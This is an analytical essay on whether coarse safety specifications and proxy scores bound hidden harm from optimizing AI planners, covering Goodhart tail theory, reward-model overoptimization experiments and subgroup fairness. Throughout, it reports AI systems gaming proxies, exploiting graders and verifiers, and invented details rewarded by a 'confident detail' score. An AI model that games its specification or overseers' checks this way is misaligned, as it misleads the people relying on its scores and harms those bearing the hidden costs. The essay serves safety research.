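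They think confining a superintelligent system would take millions if not billions of variables, so this argument gives much less support to a specification with a handful of caps. They also concede that an extremely powerful system could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values. The method is meant to stop the system before it takes control.

The method also protects against sweeping changes much better than against local ones. Moving 990 units of pollution from 99 districts into one wouldn't measurably change the air pressure in Dhaka, for example. Adding variables would help only if some of them measured the districts separately. Armstrong and Levinstein's rules for choosing variables show why this is difficult. The rules exclude the AI system's own electricity use, because it reveals at once whether the system is on, but allow a whole region's use if the system's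 share is too small to distinguish from noise. A harm that changes the region's electricity use by a similarly small amount would be just as hard to detect.

Chaos is a further complication. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that any action can have unpredictable effects on something like the weather, even in a coarse description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI system that changes the result of a very close election by serving an erratic voter apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as high impact, so they compare probabilities that the system can estimate in advance. The same approach is reasonable for the relocation argument, because a planner can't deliberately choose a plan for savings or effects that it can't predict.

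Some large harms need very few resources. Changing a few lines of the software that controls an electricity grid takes almost no energy or money but can black out a city. The blackout would violate a limit on the grid's load, but the verifier has to check the plan before anyone carries it out. The world model must therefore predict the blackout from the software change, or assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

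It also matters where a variable is measured and over how long. Science News Explores' *How loud is too loud?* describes a research review that found that an average of 75 decibels or less over 24 hours would protect virtually all children from hearing loss caused by noise. But a nearby explosion can damage hearing immediately. Because these averages are of sound energy, a silent day with a hundredth of a second at 144 decibels, about as loud as a gunshot, would meet the limit. The average works well in ordinary life because quiet days rarely include explosions. Someone who gained from a single blast could keep the average low and still cause the damage. The 80-decibel limit doesn't have this gap if it applies at every moment and at the listener's ear.

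### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general reason to expect coarse descriptions to capture what matters, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He discusses it in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* divides it into two claims. One is that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much simpler than the system itself. The other is that many kinds of minds will learn roughly the same simple summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use.

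A sealed tank of air holds an enormous number of molecules, but their effect on a gauge outside depends almost entirely on a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. If most systems are like this, their internal details affect distant people mainly through a few such quantities, and a specification that limits those quantities also limits the distant harm.

Some of davidad's optimism about short safety specifications comes from this idea. He hopes that natural abstractions will make the best formal descriptions "shockingly compact", and he is particularly encouraged by attempts by the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant to formalize boundaries, such as the one between a person and their surroundings. *Safety First* quotes a passage from another discussion of the plan that shows a limit of this approach. A specification that forbids an AI system from crossing people's boundaries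 could protect them from violence and pandemics. But it probably couldn't ensure that nobody dies of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and the system would have to cross it to intervene.

The hypothesis concerns what matters at a distance, but many harms are local. The people in the most polluted district live inside the system that the average summarizes. Even if nothing outside the 100 districts depends on how pollution is distributed among them, the distribution still determines who falls ill.

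An agent can also make a detail matter far away by acting on it. The characters in a password have almost no physical effect on anything outside the computer that stores them. But if someone uses the password to take control of a dam, a single character can determine whether a valley floods.

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes that different minds will settle on the same summaries, arguing that the summaries depend on a mind's senses, environment, constraints and goals. It illustrates the role of goals with a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for black pixels in the central 4-by-4 square and white ones around the rim. Even if the players are otherwise identical and both need short programs, the first will probably learn to think in terms of halves, and the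 second in terms of centre and rim.

The example also applies to safety specifications. Suppose a specification counts the black pixels in the top half, and the count is eight. The count is the same whether all eight lie in the central square or on the rim. If the harm depends on how many are on the rim, the specification can't measure it, even though the number on the rim is a natural variable for the first player.

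A defender of the hypothesis replied that it doesn't require minds to have similar goals. A narrow player may need only some of the natural abstractions, but a highly capable agent that pursues many goals will need nearly all of them, because working without them is less efficient. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable general-purpose agents with different goals failed to converge on the same abstractions. Even if they do converge, a specification's author may have left out some of the summaries that matter for safety. For example, a capable planner may use the distinction between centre and rim when the specification counts only halves.

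The evidence for the hypothesis is still limited. *Natural Abstractions*, a review that formalizes several of Wentworth's results, criticizes the programme for relying on theorems about infinite limits, when people and machines use abstractions in finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and later acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he had expected. This gap matters for a safety specification because a theorem about what remains at an infinite distance doesn't quantify the harm that a hidden detail can do nearby. The programme is also small, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

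### Planners that don't look for loopholes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that the danger depends on how the planner makes decisions. He starts with a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only goal is a high score. A plan that scores well because of a grading error meets that goal as well as one that does what people intended. Searching through more plans makes this worse, because the plan with the highest score is more likely to be one the grader has greatly overrated. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

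But he thinks that capable agents needn't work in this way. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares only about how she would rate his plans. This child works out that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve spending time near the teacher, so he does that and studies less. The other version cares about working hard. He may understand his mother equally well, but he has no reason to choose a plan that would merely impress her.

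Turner adds that people usually consider only a few plans and spend most of their effort coming up with good ones. An agent that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking has a reason to avoid plans that exploit mistakes in its judgment, because such plans wouldn't produce diamonds. On this view, an exhaustive search for the highest score is a poor model of intelligent planning, and results about such searches exaggerate the danger.

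The main reply is that strong selection has to happen somewhere. People must instil the second child's values, and they may get them slightly wrong. A child who values difficult challenges instead of hard work might keep enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. Considering only three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, because its safety depends on how it came up with those three. Turner answers that values needn't be perfect. A person obsessed with pink diamonds and another obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds. The critics counter that trainers might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI system for it, and the system might then learn to value pictures.

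Turner's argument supports the coarse-bound view only if the planner cares about the hidden harm. The planner in the district example only compares prices. If it cared about the residents, it would reject the list that makes people ill, even though the cap allows it. If it merely has no interest in loopholes, it still gains 0.1 for each unit it moves.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related distinction about helpers, AI models that people use to train or monitor a main system. A main system that gets its training signal from a helper is more likely to exploit the helper's weaknesses than one whose goal is largely independent of the helper's output. A planner that needs a verifier's approval falls between these cases. Its objective may not include the specification, but it can't carry out a plan that the verifier rejects, so it has some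 incentive to learn what the verifier accepts.

The planner in davidad's 2022 draft is close to the design that Turner criticizes. It would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, to search for policies that do well on formal statements of people's preferences within the world model. Other AI services would look for scenarios that satisfy the current statements but that people would strongly disapprove of, so the design doesn't rely on the policies to account for anything the statements leave out.

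## How rare extremes decide the outcome

When a planner examines n plans and keeps the one with the best score, the harm it causes depends on how often very harmful plans also score very well. Researchers study this by splitting a plan's score into two parts:

M = G + ξ

M is the plan's measured merit, which the planner can compute. G is its true merit, which counts every harm. The remainder ξ (xi) is the amount by which M exceeds G, roughly the harm missing from the model. In the district example, sending all the pollution to the last district gives the plan an M of 1,100. If the resulting illness is as bad as losing 300 units of value, G is 800 and ξ is 300.

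The danger comes from variation in the error ξ across plans, especially from the few plans where ξ is largest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no damage, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, in which a tail is heavy if F̄(x), the chance that a value exceeds x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without limit for every t > 0. All other tails are light. Adult height has a light tail, and the tallest of a million people is less than twice as tall as the tallest of a hundred. The richest of a million people may own thousands of times as much as the richest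 of a hundred, because wealth has a heavy tail.

Suppose first that every plan has the same true merit. The planner then picks the plan with the largest error ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of n errors grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n). If they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so an average of n/x² of the n plans have an error above x. That average is one when x = √n, so the largest error is typically about √n.

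| Plans examined | Largest normal error (average) | Largest Pareto error (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

Searching ten thousand times harder nearly doubles the largest normal error and multiplies the largest Pareto error by a hundred.

Some heavy tails are lighter than this one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers a family of distributions, some of them heavy-tailed, in which the best of n scores grows no faster than a power of log n. If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−√x), for example, the largest of n values is typically about (ln n)², which is 21 for a hundred plans and 191 for a million.

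Hidden harm can also have a maximum, like the 1,000 units that the pollution cap allows in any one district. Below that maximum, harm can still grow as quickly as under a heavy tail.

### When true merit varies too

If plans also differ in true merit, a plan can score high by being good or by hiding a lot of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out which of these mainly accounts for high scores when G and ξ are statistically independent. They modeled a harder search as keeping a smaller fraction of plans, those with the highest M.

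If G and ξ are both normal, the average true merit of the remaining plans keeps rising. If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, it rises to a plateau. If ξ instead follows a power law, as in the Pareto example, average true merit rises, then falls back to what it would have been without any search. By then, nearly every remaining plan scores high because of an extreme error, and since errors are independent of merit, these plans are no better than average.

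A high correlation between M and G gives surprisingly little protection against power-law errors. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of plans may be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. Selection can be much stricter before it backfires if true merit also has a heavy tail. In one such simulation, true merit started to fall only when El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept about one plan in four million.

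Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for broader classes of distributions, again assuming independence. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than true merit's, average true merit returns to its starting level as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true merit has no upper limit, average true merit rises without limit.

Heavy-tailed error may not reduce true merit until a search covers many candidates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated searches over up to 512 candidates with several kinds of error. With very heavy tails, true merit peaked and then fell within this range. With a milder heavy-tailed error, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theorem implies that it must eventually return to its starting level.

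### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption of independence. They classify what happens as the planner requires M to exceed a higher and higher threshold m:

| Outcome | Average true merit of the remaining plans | Correlation between M and G among them |
|---|---|---|
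| None | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call any case "strong" if the correlation among top plans turns negative. Their power-law example fits that definition but counts as weak in this table, because true merit falls back to its average and no lower.

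Majka and El-Mhamdi's main result for light tails assumes that G and ξ are jointly normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ, and c for their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If a is larger than b, then for large m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The left side is the average true merit of plans whose measured merit exceeds m. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 4/5. Each extra unit of measured merit therefore brings 0.8 units of true merit and 0.2 units of hidden harm. Yet M becomes a poorer guide to which of the remaining plans is best:

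| Plans kept | Share of all plans | Average true merit | Correlation between M and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| M above 5 | About 1 in 79 | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| M above 10 | About 1 in 260,000 | 8.4 | 0.37 |

The correlation fades because the remaining plans have almost the same score. Most plans with M above 10 score only slightly above 10, while their true merit still varies by almost a full unit around the value predicted from their score. This is the benign outcome, so a fading correlation is not in itself a sign of harm.

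Their heavy-tailed example ends much worse. True merit is never negative and averages 1. The error follows a power law and tends to be largest where true merit is smallest. As the threshold rises, the average true merit of the plans that score above it falls towards zero. If the error has the same Pareto distribution as before, about one plan in 400 scores above 20, and those plans have an average true merit of about 1/400.

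Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that true merit falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter. Their comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer plans reach a given threshold when the tail is lighter. By their formula, average true merit is approximately equal to the fraction of plans kept, whatever the exponent, so a planner that examines a given number of plans does about equally badly in every case. The damage occurs because large errors are linked to low merit and the error's tail is heavy enough for errors to dominate the score.

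### Whether hidden harm pays

For hidden harm, it is stranger than it may appear to assume that G and ξ are independent. Suppose two plans differ only in that one does an extra unit of harm that the model can't register. Their scores are equal, but the more harmful plan has a true merit G one unit lower and a ξ one unit higher. For G and ξ to be independent, plans with an extra unit of hidden harm must on average score a full unit higher, enough to offset the harm.

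The formula for normal distributions can be read the same way. The variance of M is a + b + 2c, and its covariance with hidden harm is b + c, so each extra unit of measured merit comes with (b + c)/(a + b + 2c) units of hidden harm on average. If harm has no relation to the score, c equals −b, this fraction is zero, and each extra unit of measured merit is a full unit of true merit. The chosen plan then has the same expected harm whether the planner examined one plan or a million, even with a heavy tail.

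If hidden harm raises measured merit enough, true merit can fall even without a heavy tail. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each unit gained in measured merit comes with 1.25 more units of hidden harm and a fall of 0.25 in true merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome for light tails, but they require a to exceed b, which excludes this case. Kwa and colleagues give another exception, in which true merit is normally distributed and the score is exact except for plans with true merit between −1 and 1, where it has a large normal error. A hard search then ends up with plans in that range, although much better ones exist.

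Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a similar effect in language models that write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores are normal, and that correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. A short search benefits from the higher average of the correct answers. A long search depends on the extremes, which mostly come from the wrong ones. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

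n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the turning point n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000, and if they differ by 0.2, about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread of the scores can therefore make the predicted turning point far too high or too low.

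El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that true merit can fall without limit as the optimizer searches harder. This happens in their worst case, where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true merit, but its tail is heaviest for the worst plans. A tester who checked only the error's average and variance could not tell the disastrous plans from the others.

### Measurements of overoptimization

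The best evidence comes from language models trained with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Here, M is the reward model's score. Overoptimization occurs when this score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized against the proxies in two ways, by choosing the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. Gold quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed the curve

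R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues proposed this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that their curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

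If the proxy's errors and gold quality had been normally distributed and independent of each other, quality would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality, which is compatible with this explanation. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. They compared only these two sizes, but the result fits poorly with the expectation that more capable planners do more harm.

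Newer measurements include steep declines. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions, scoring its answers against a written list of criteria, and tested it on a different medical benchmark. Its true score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model that lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions as its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In total, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

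Other studies find that quality levels off. Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from their original behaviour. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy score did not reflect better true quality, but true quality had fallen by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the small decline to the penalty, and quality fell further in a run where they loosened it.

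Their experiment also tests whether optimization increases flaws that merely go unnoticed. They trained models against two proxies, neither of which checked facts. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 83 to 95 percent before training. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, compared with 10 to 21 percent before. Neither proxy penalised or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer, and such agreement didn't become more common. The relocation argument predicts this result if it includes the condition that harm must raise the score. The result contradicts the looser idea that optimization worsens everything a specification fails to measure.

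Declines were rare in Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question, they found failures only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per question, one reward model did worse when it saw mathematical answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 answers and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. Removing the question resembles removing a variable from a world model. But the drop largely vanished when Gui and colleagues masked the question and kept the usual format, so the missing information alone probably did not cause it.

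Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much true quality improves at the best search length, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, as if the planner were choosing among normally distributed values with noisy information. This is encouraging about the shape of ordinary quality scores, but it doesn't measure the loss from searching past the peak.

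### What the tails of real errors look like

Few researchers have looked at the tails directly. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found that most sets of scores were close to normally distributed. One set was ambiguous, with a single outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also used an algorithm to search for texts with unusually high scores, and the scores it found were not high enough to suggest a heavy tail. But it could examine only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it may have missed extreme ones.

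These tests measure the tail of M, and Kwa and colleagues infer from this that the error probably has a light tail too. The inference is reasonable for a reward model that misjudges answers, since a huge error would usually produce a huge score. It is much weaker for a harm that the score leaves out altogether. For example, a plan to change a power grid's software could have an ordinary score and an enormous ξ, because M doesn't count the blackout the plan causes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the related suggestion that the error's tail may mostly reflect how bad the worst outcomes really are.

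Even direct measurements of ξ would leave the rarest cases uncertain. Standard methods estimate a tail from the most extreme observations. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that using only a few of them makes the estimate noisy, while using more brings in values that don't belong to the tail. Gui and colleagues prove a more basic limit, which is that a defect affecting only a fraction δ of plans at the top of the ranking remains almost invisible until the search covers about 1/δ plans. Testing a thousand plans therefore can't guarantee good behaviour in a search over a million.

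Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the tail of the gap between the true goal and its proxy, because people can't write down their true goal. For general-purpose AI, they consider the strong outcome a "plausible default", because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They want a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

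Their point about the breaking point is well supported. Small differences in spread change n* enough to make it hard to predict, and Gui and colleagues could set useful limits on search only because they had correct answers to check against. Such answers are usually unavailable for a harm below the resolution of the specification.

The claim about the default is weaker. Not knowing the shape of a tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and a heavy tail that is independent of true merit only leads a planner to choose plans of average merit. For true merit to fall to its minimum, large errors must also concentrate among bad plans. Harm can grow along an unconstrained dimension, but it also has to raise the score, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment the flaw that didn't raise the score didn't grow or shrink. The laboratory results range from slow improvement to severe decline, so they don't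 establish any one outcome as the default.

A limit on search could be justified without that claim. Even a small chance that the hidden harm is both catastrophic and beneficial to the planner may outweigh the gain from a longer search. If merit is normally distributed, searching a million plans instead of a thousand raises the merit of the best one by only about half.

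## Small groups hidden inside acceptable averages

An average over a whole population doesn't show who bears the harm, so a specification's author may add limits for large groups. A bank could require its loan software to approve men and women at the same rate, and people of every race at the same rate. The dispute is then about smaller groups within those the limits cover, such as the women of one race, or a single neighbourhood in a region with a pollution cap.

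Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrated the problem with a toy classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. In a version with invented races, half the population is blue and half is green, half are men and half are women, and race and gender are independent. Each of the four combinations therefore makes up a quarter of the population. The classifier accepts every blue man and every green woman, and rejects everyone else:

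| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Blue and green together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a lender approves men and women at the same rate, and blue and green people at the same rate, but never lends to blue women or green men. Comparing approval rates by gender or by color alone would not reveal the exclusion. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can be intentional or inadvertent.

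If both races and both genders must have an acceptance rate of 50 percent, the classifier can still accept any share t of blue men, from 0 to 1. It must then accept 1 − t of blue women to keep the rate for blue people at 50 percent, and 1 − t of green men to keep the rate for men at 50 percent. The rate for green women must then be t. A classifier that treats the four groups alike has t = ½, and the toy classifier has t = 1.

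The freedom in subgroup rates grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups, each with its own rate between 0 and 100 percent. Fixing the overall rate and requiring the two groups on each attribute to have equal rates imposes only 11 equations, which leaves 1,013 degrees of freedom.

An optimizer uses this freedom only if doing so improves its objective. Suppose each of the four groups has 100 members, and the bank earns 1.1 from each blue man it accepts and 1.0 from anyone else. Accepting half of each group earns 50 × 1.1 + 150 × 1.0 = 205. The toy classifier earns 100 × 1.1 + 100 × 1.0 = 210, the most the limits allow.

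In this case the group limits cause the worst treatment. If the bank only had to accept 200 people in total, it would take all the blue men and any 100 of the others. If it spread those 100 places evenly, it would accept a third each of the blue women, the green men and the green women. With the group limits, accepting all the blue men uses up every place for blue people and every place for men. The bank must then reject all the blue women and all the green men, although it earns as much from them as from the green women it accepts.

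The bank has this incentive because one combination of race and gender is worth more than the separate effects of race and gender added together. Suppose instead that a green woman is worth 1.0, and that being blue and being a man each add 0.1. A blue man and a green woman are then worth 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 together, and a blue woman and a green man are worth 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. The bank earns the same at every value of t, so it gains nothing by moving away from equal treatment.

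The arithmetic that capped pollution in every district also limits the harm to smaller groups. If the average harm in a large group is c, a smaller group that makes up a share s of it can average at most c ÷ s. Blue women are half of all women, so a rejection rate of 50 percent among women allows a rate of 100 percent among blue women. If the bank rejected only 5 percent of women, it could reject at most 10 percent of blue women. But with ten attributes and equal subgroups, the smallest group of women is 1 in 512. To keep that group's rejection rate below 50 percent by this rule alone, the bank would have to reject fewer than one woman in a thousand.

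### Subgroups in trained classifiers

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether ordinary training leads to hidden unfairness of this kind. They trained linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of a case's features with a threshold, on four public datasets. They measured the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that a classifier marks as positive. In the data on communities and crime, for example, a false positive is a community that the classifier wrongly flags for high violent crime.

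For one set of classifiers, they limited differences in this rate between groups defined by a single protected attribute, such as gender or race. They then ran an auditing program that searched combinations of attributes for the subgroup with the largest violation. For comparison, they trained other classifiers with limits on the subgroups themselves.

Their measure of a violation takes account of the subgroup's size:

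violation = (share of all cases that are truly negative and in the subgroup) × (difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate)

In the paper's example, a violation of 0.026 corresponds to a difference of 26 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 10 percent of the population.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup violations under single-attribute limits |
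|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Fell, but much less than under subgroup limits |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Fell almost as much as under subgroup limits |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | Fell, but much less than under subgroup limits |
| Student | 396 | 5 | No consistent relation to the single-attribute limits |

Limits on single attributes did much worse than limits on subgroups in three of the four datasets. On the Student data, the best classifier with single-attribute limits still had a subgroup violation of 0.002, and its error rate was more than 3 percentage points higher than an unrestricted classifier's. With subgroup limits, Kearns and colleagues reduced the violation to zero while raising the error rate by about 2 points.

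On the Communities and Crime dataset, the unrestricted classifier had a violation of 0.026 and an error rate of 12 percent. Subgroup limits reduced the violation to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16 percent. The gap between the two kinds of limit widened quickly as Kearns and colleagues required more fairness.

The results still support the coarse-bound view more than the toy classifier does. In every dataset except Student, tightening the single-attribute limits also reduced the worst subgroup violation. These classifiers became fairer at both scales, though less so at the finer one, rather than shifting unfairness into smaller groups as the bank did.

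It is hard to predict when coarse limits will be enough. Kearns and colleagues reject the idea that a small number of attributes makes them sufficient. Single-attribute limits worked well on Law School, which has four protected attributes and the fewest features of the four datasets, but subgroup violations remained large on Adult, which has only three protected attributes.

Some of the gap may come from how they set up the comparison. The program for single-attribute limits couldn't handle continuous attributes, so they split each one into two groups at its average. The auditing program could draw its boundaries elsewhere, so it may have found unfairness that dividing a single attribute more finely would also have revealed.

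In all the results, Kearns and colleagues also trained and audited on the same records, treating each dataset as the whole population of interest, so the figures don't show how the classifiers would treat new people. With only 396 students and a great many possible subgroups, an auditor can find some differences that arose by chance. But their auditing program could also have missed larger violations, because it used a shortcut instead of an exhaustive search, which is computationally hard in the worst case.

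The weighting by size matters most for very small groups. A violation of 0.002 could be a difference of 2 points for a tenth of the students, or of 20 points for one student in a hundred, which is about four students in this dataset. Even the worst possible treatment of a group with 2 percent of the population can't count for more than 0.02.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, criticize this weighting with an example. One group makes up 1 percent of a population, and 990 small groups make up 0.1 percent each. At first, a classifier accepts everyone in the largest group and half of each small group. It then changes to accept everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. The small groups, which contain 99 percent of the population, go from half a percentage point away from the average acceptance rate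 to about 50 points away. The largest weighted violation stays at about 0.005 because it still comes from the largest group.

An auditor that combined the 495 rejected groups into one would find a violation of about 0.25. Kearns and colleagues' auditing program can combine groups like this, but only if a linear rule on the protected attributes separates them from everyone else. Molina and Loiseau also see a case for tolerating some unfairness to very small groups, because a system that discriminates against one person in a thousand is arguably still somewhat fair, and it might be possible to compensate that person directly. Their argument is less persuasive when the harm is an injury or a death.

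### When single-attribute limits are enough

Molina and Loiseau worked out when fairness on single attributes guarantees fairness for subgroups. They measure unfairness between two groups by the logarithm of the ratio of their rates:

unfairness = |ln(rate of one group ÷ rate of the other)|

Equal rates give 0, and a ratio of about 1.105 gives 0.1. The unfairness on an attribute such as gender is the largest value between any two of its groups. Subgroup unfairness is the largest value between any two subgroups defined by combinations of attributes, however small.

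Their main result is that subgroup unfairness is at most the sum of the unfairness values for the single attributes, provided two conditions hold. The attributes must be independent in the population, so that knowing a person's gender reveals nothing about their race. They must also be independent among people who receive the same prediction.

The reason is easiest to see for acceptance rates and two attributes:

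1. By Bayes' rule, a subgroup's acceptance rate equals the overall rate multiplied by the subgroup's share of accepted people and divided by its share of the population.
2. Under the two conditions, each of these shares splits into a share for race times a share for gender.
3. The subgroup's rate is therefore the overall rate times two factors. One is the acceptance rate for the person's race divided by the overall rate, and the other is the same ratio for gender.
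4. When two subgroups are compared, the overall rate cancels. Logarithms turn the remaining product into a sum, with one term for each attribute.

Small differences can therefore add up. Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 30 percent and ten yes-or-no attributes each split the population in half. For every attribute, one half has an acceptance rate of 31.5 percent and the other 28.5 percent, which is an unfairness of 0.1. The sum over all ten is 1, so the ratio between two subgroups' acceptance rates can reach e¹, or about 2.7. In that case, about 49 percent of people on the favoured side of all ten attributes are accepted, compared with about 18 percent of people on the other side of all ten.

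That difference is large compared with the ten single-attribute differences, but it has a known upper limit. If the bank wants no subgroup's acceptance rate to be more than 1.5 times another's, the ten values can add up to at most ln 1.5, or about 0.4, so a limit of 0.04 on each attribute is enough. If all the single-attribute differences are zero, all subgroups must have the same rate.

The toy classifier also has no single-attribute differences, but it breaks the second condition. Race and gender are independent in its population, but among the people it accepts, every blue person is a man and every green person is a woman, so race determines gender. Molina and Loiseau give a milder example, which corresponds to t = ¾ in the bank's case. Two of the four subgroups have a rate of 75 percent and the other two have 25 percent, yet every single-attribute difference is still zero.

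The first condition describes the population, which the planner may be unable to change, but the second depends on whom the planner accepts. When the bank accepts all the blue men because they are worth slightly more, it also destroys the independence the guarantee relies on. An author who checked the second condition on last year's decisions could not assume it would hold for a new classifier that a search had picked for its profits.

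Even without such pressure, Molina and Loiseau think real data almost never satisfy the conditions exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, the full conditions require independence among rejected people as well as accepted ones. Suppose accepted people are more often blue and more often men than rejected people. If race and gender are independent within both groups, combining the groups makes blue people more likely than others to be men, which violates the first condition. The full conditions can therefore hold only if acceptance rates vary with at most one attribute. The calculation with ten attributes avoids this problem because it compares only acceptance rates, for which independence among accepted people is enough.

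Molina and Loiseau also prove an approximate version, which adds an allowance for dependence to the sum of the single-attribute values. The allowance is

2√2 × s ÷ √δ

where s measures how far the attributes are from satisfying the two conditions, and δ is the share of comparisons between people that the guarantee may leave out. With s = 0.1 and δ = 10 percent, the allowance is about 0.9, which multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4. Reducing δ to 0.1 percent makes the allowance ten times as large and multiplies the permitted ratio by more than 7,000. Coarse measurements thus say something useful about most people, but next to nothing about the smallest groups.

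Molina and Loiseau tested these ideas on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, with a classifier they had trained to predict poverty. For 12 different sets of eight protected attributes, the sum of the single-attribute values was reasonably close to the true subgroup unfairness on average, but the guaranteed bound was much too loose to be useful in practice. The good approximation is some evidence that attributes usually combine in a simple way. However, they did not require the classifier to satisfy limits on single attributes. A planner that met such limits while gaining from unusual combinations of attributes would be a harder test.

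### A chatbot that harmed a vulnerable minority

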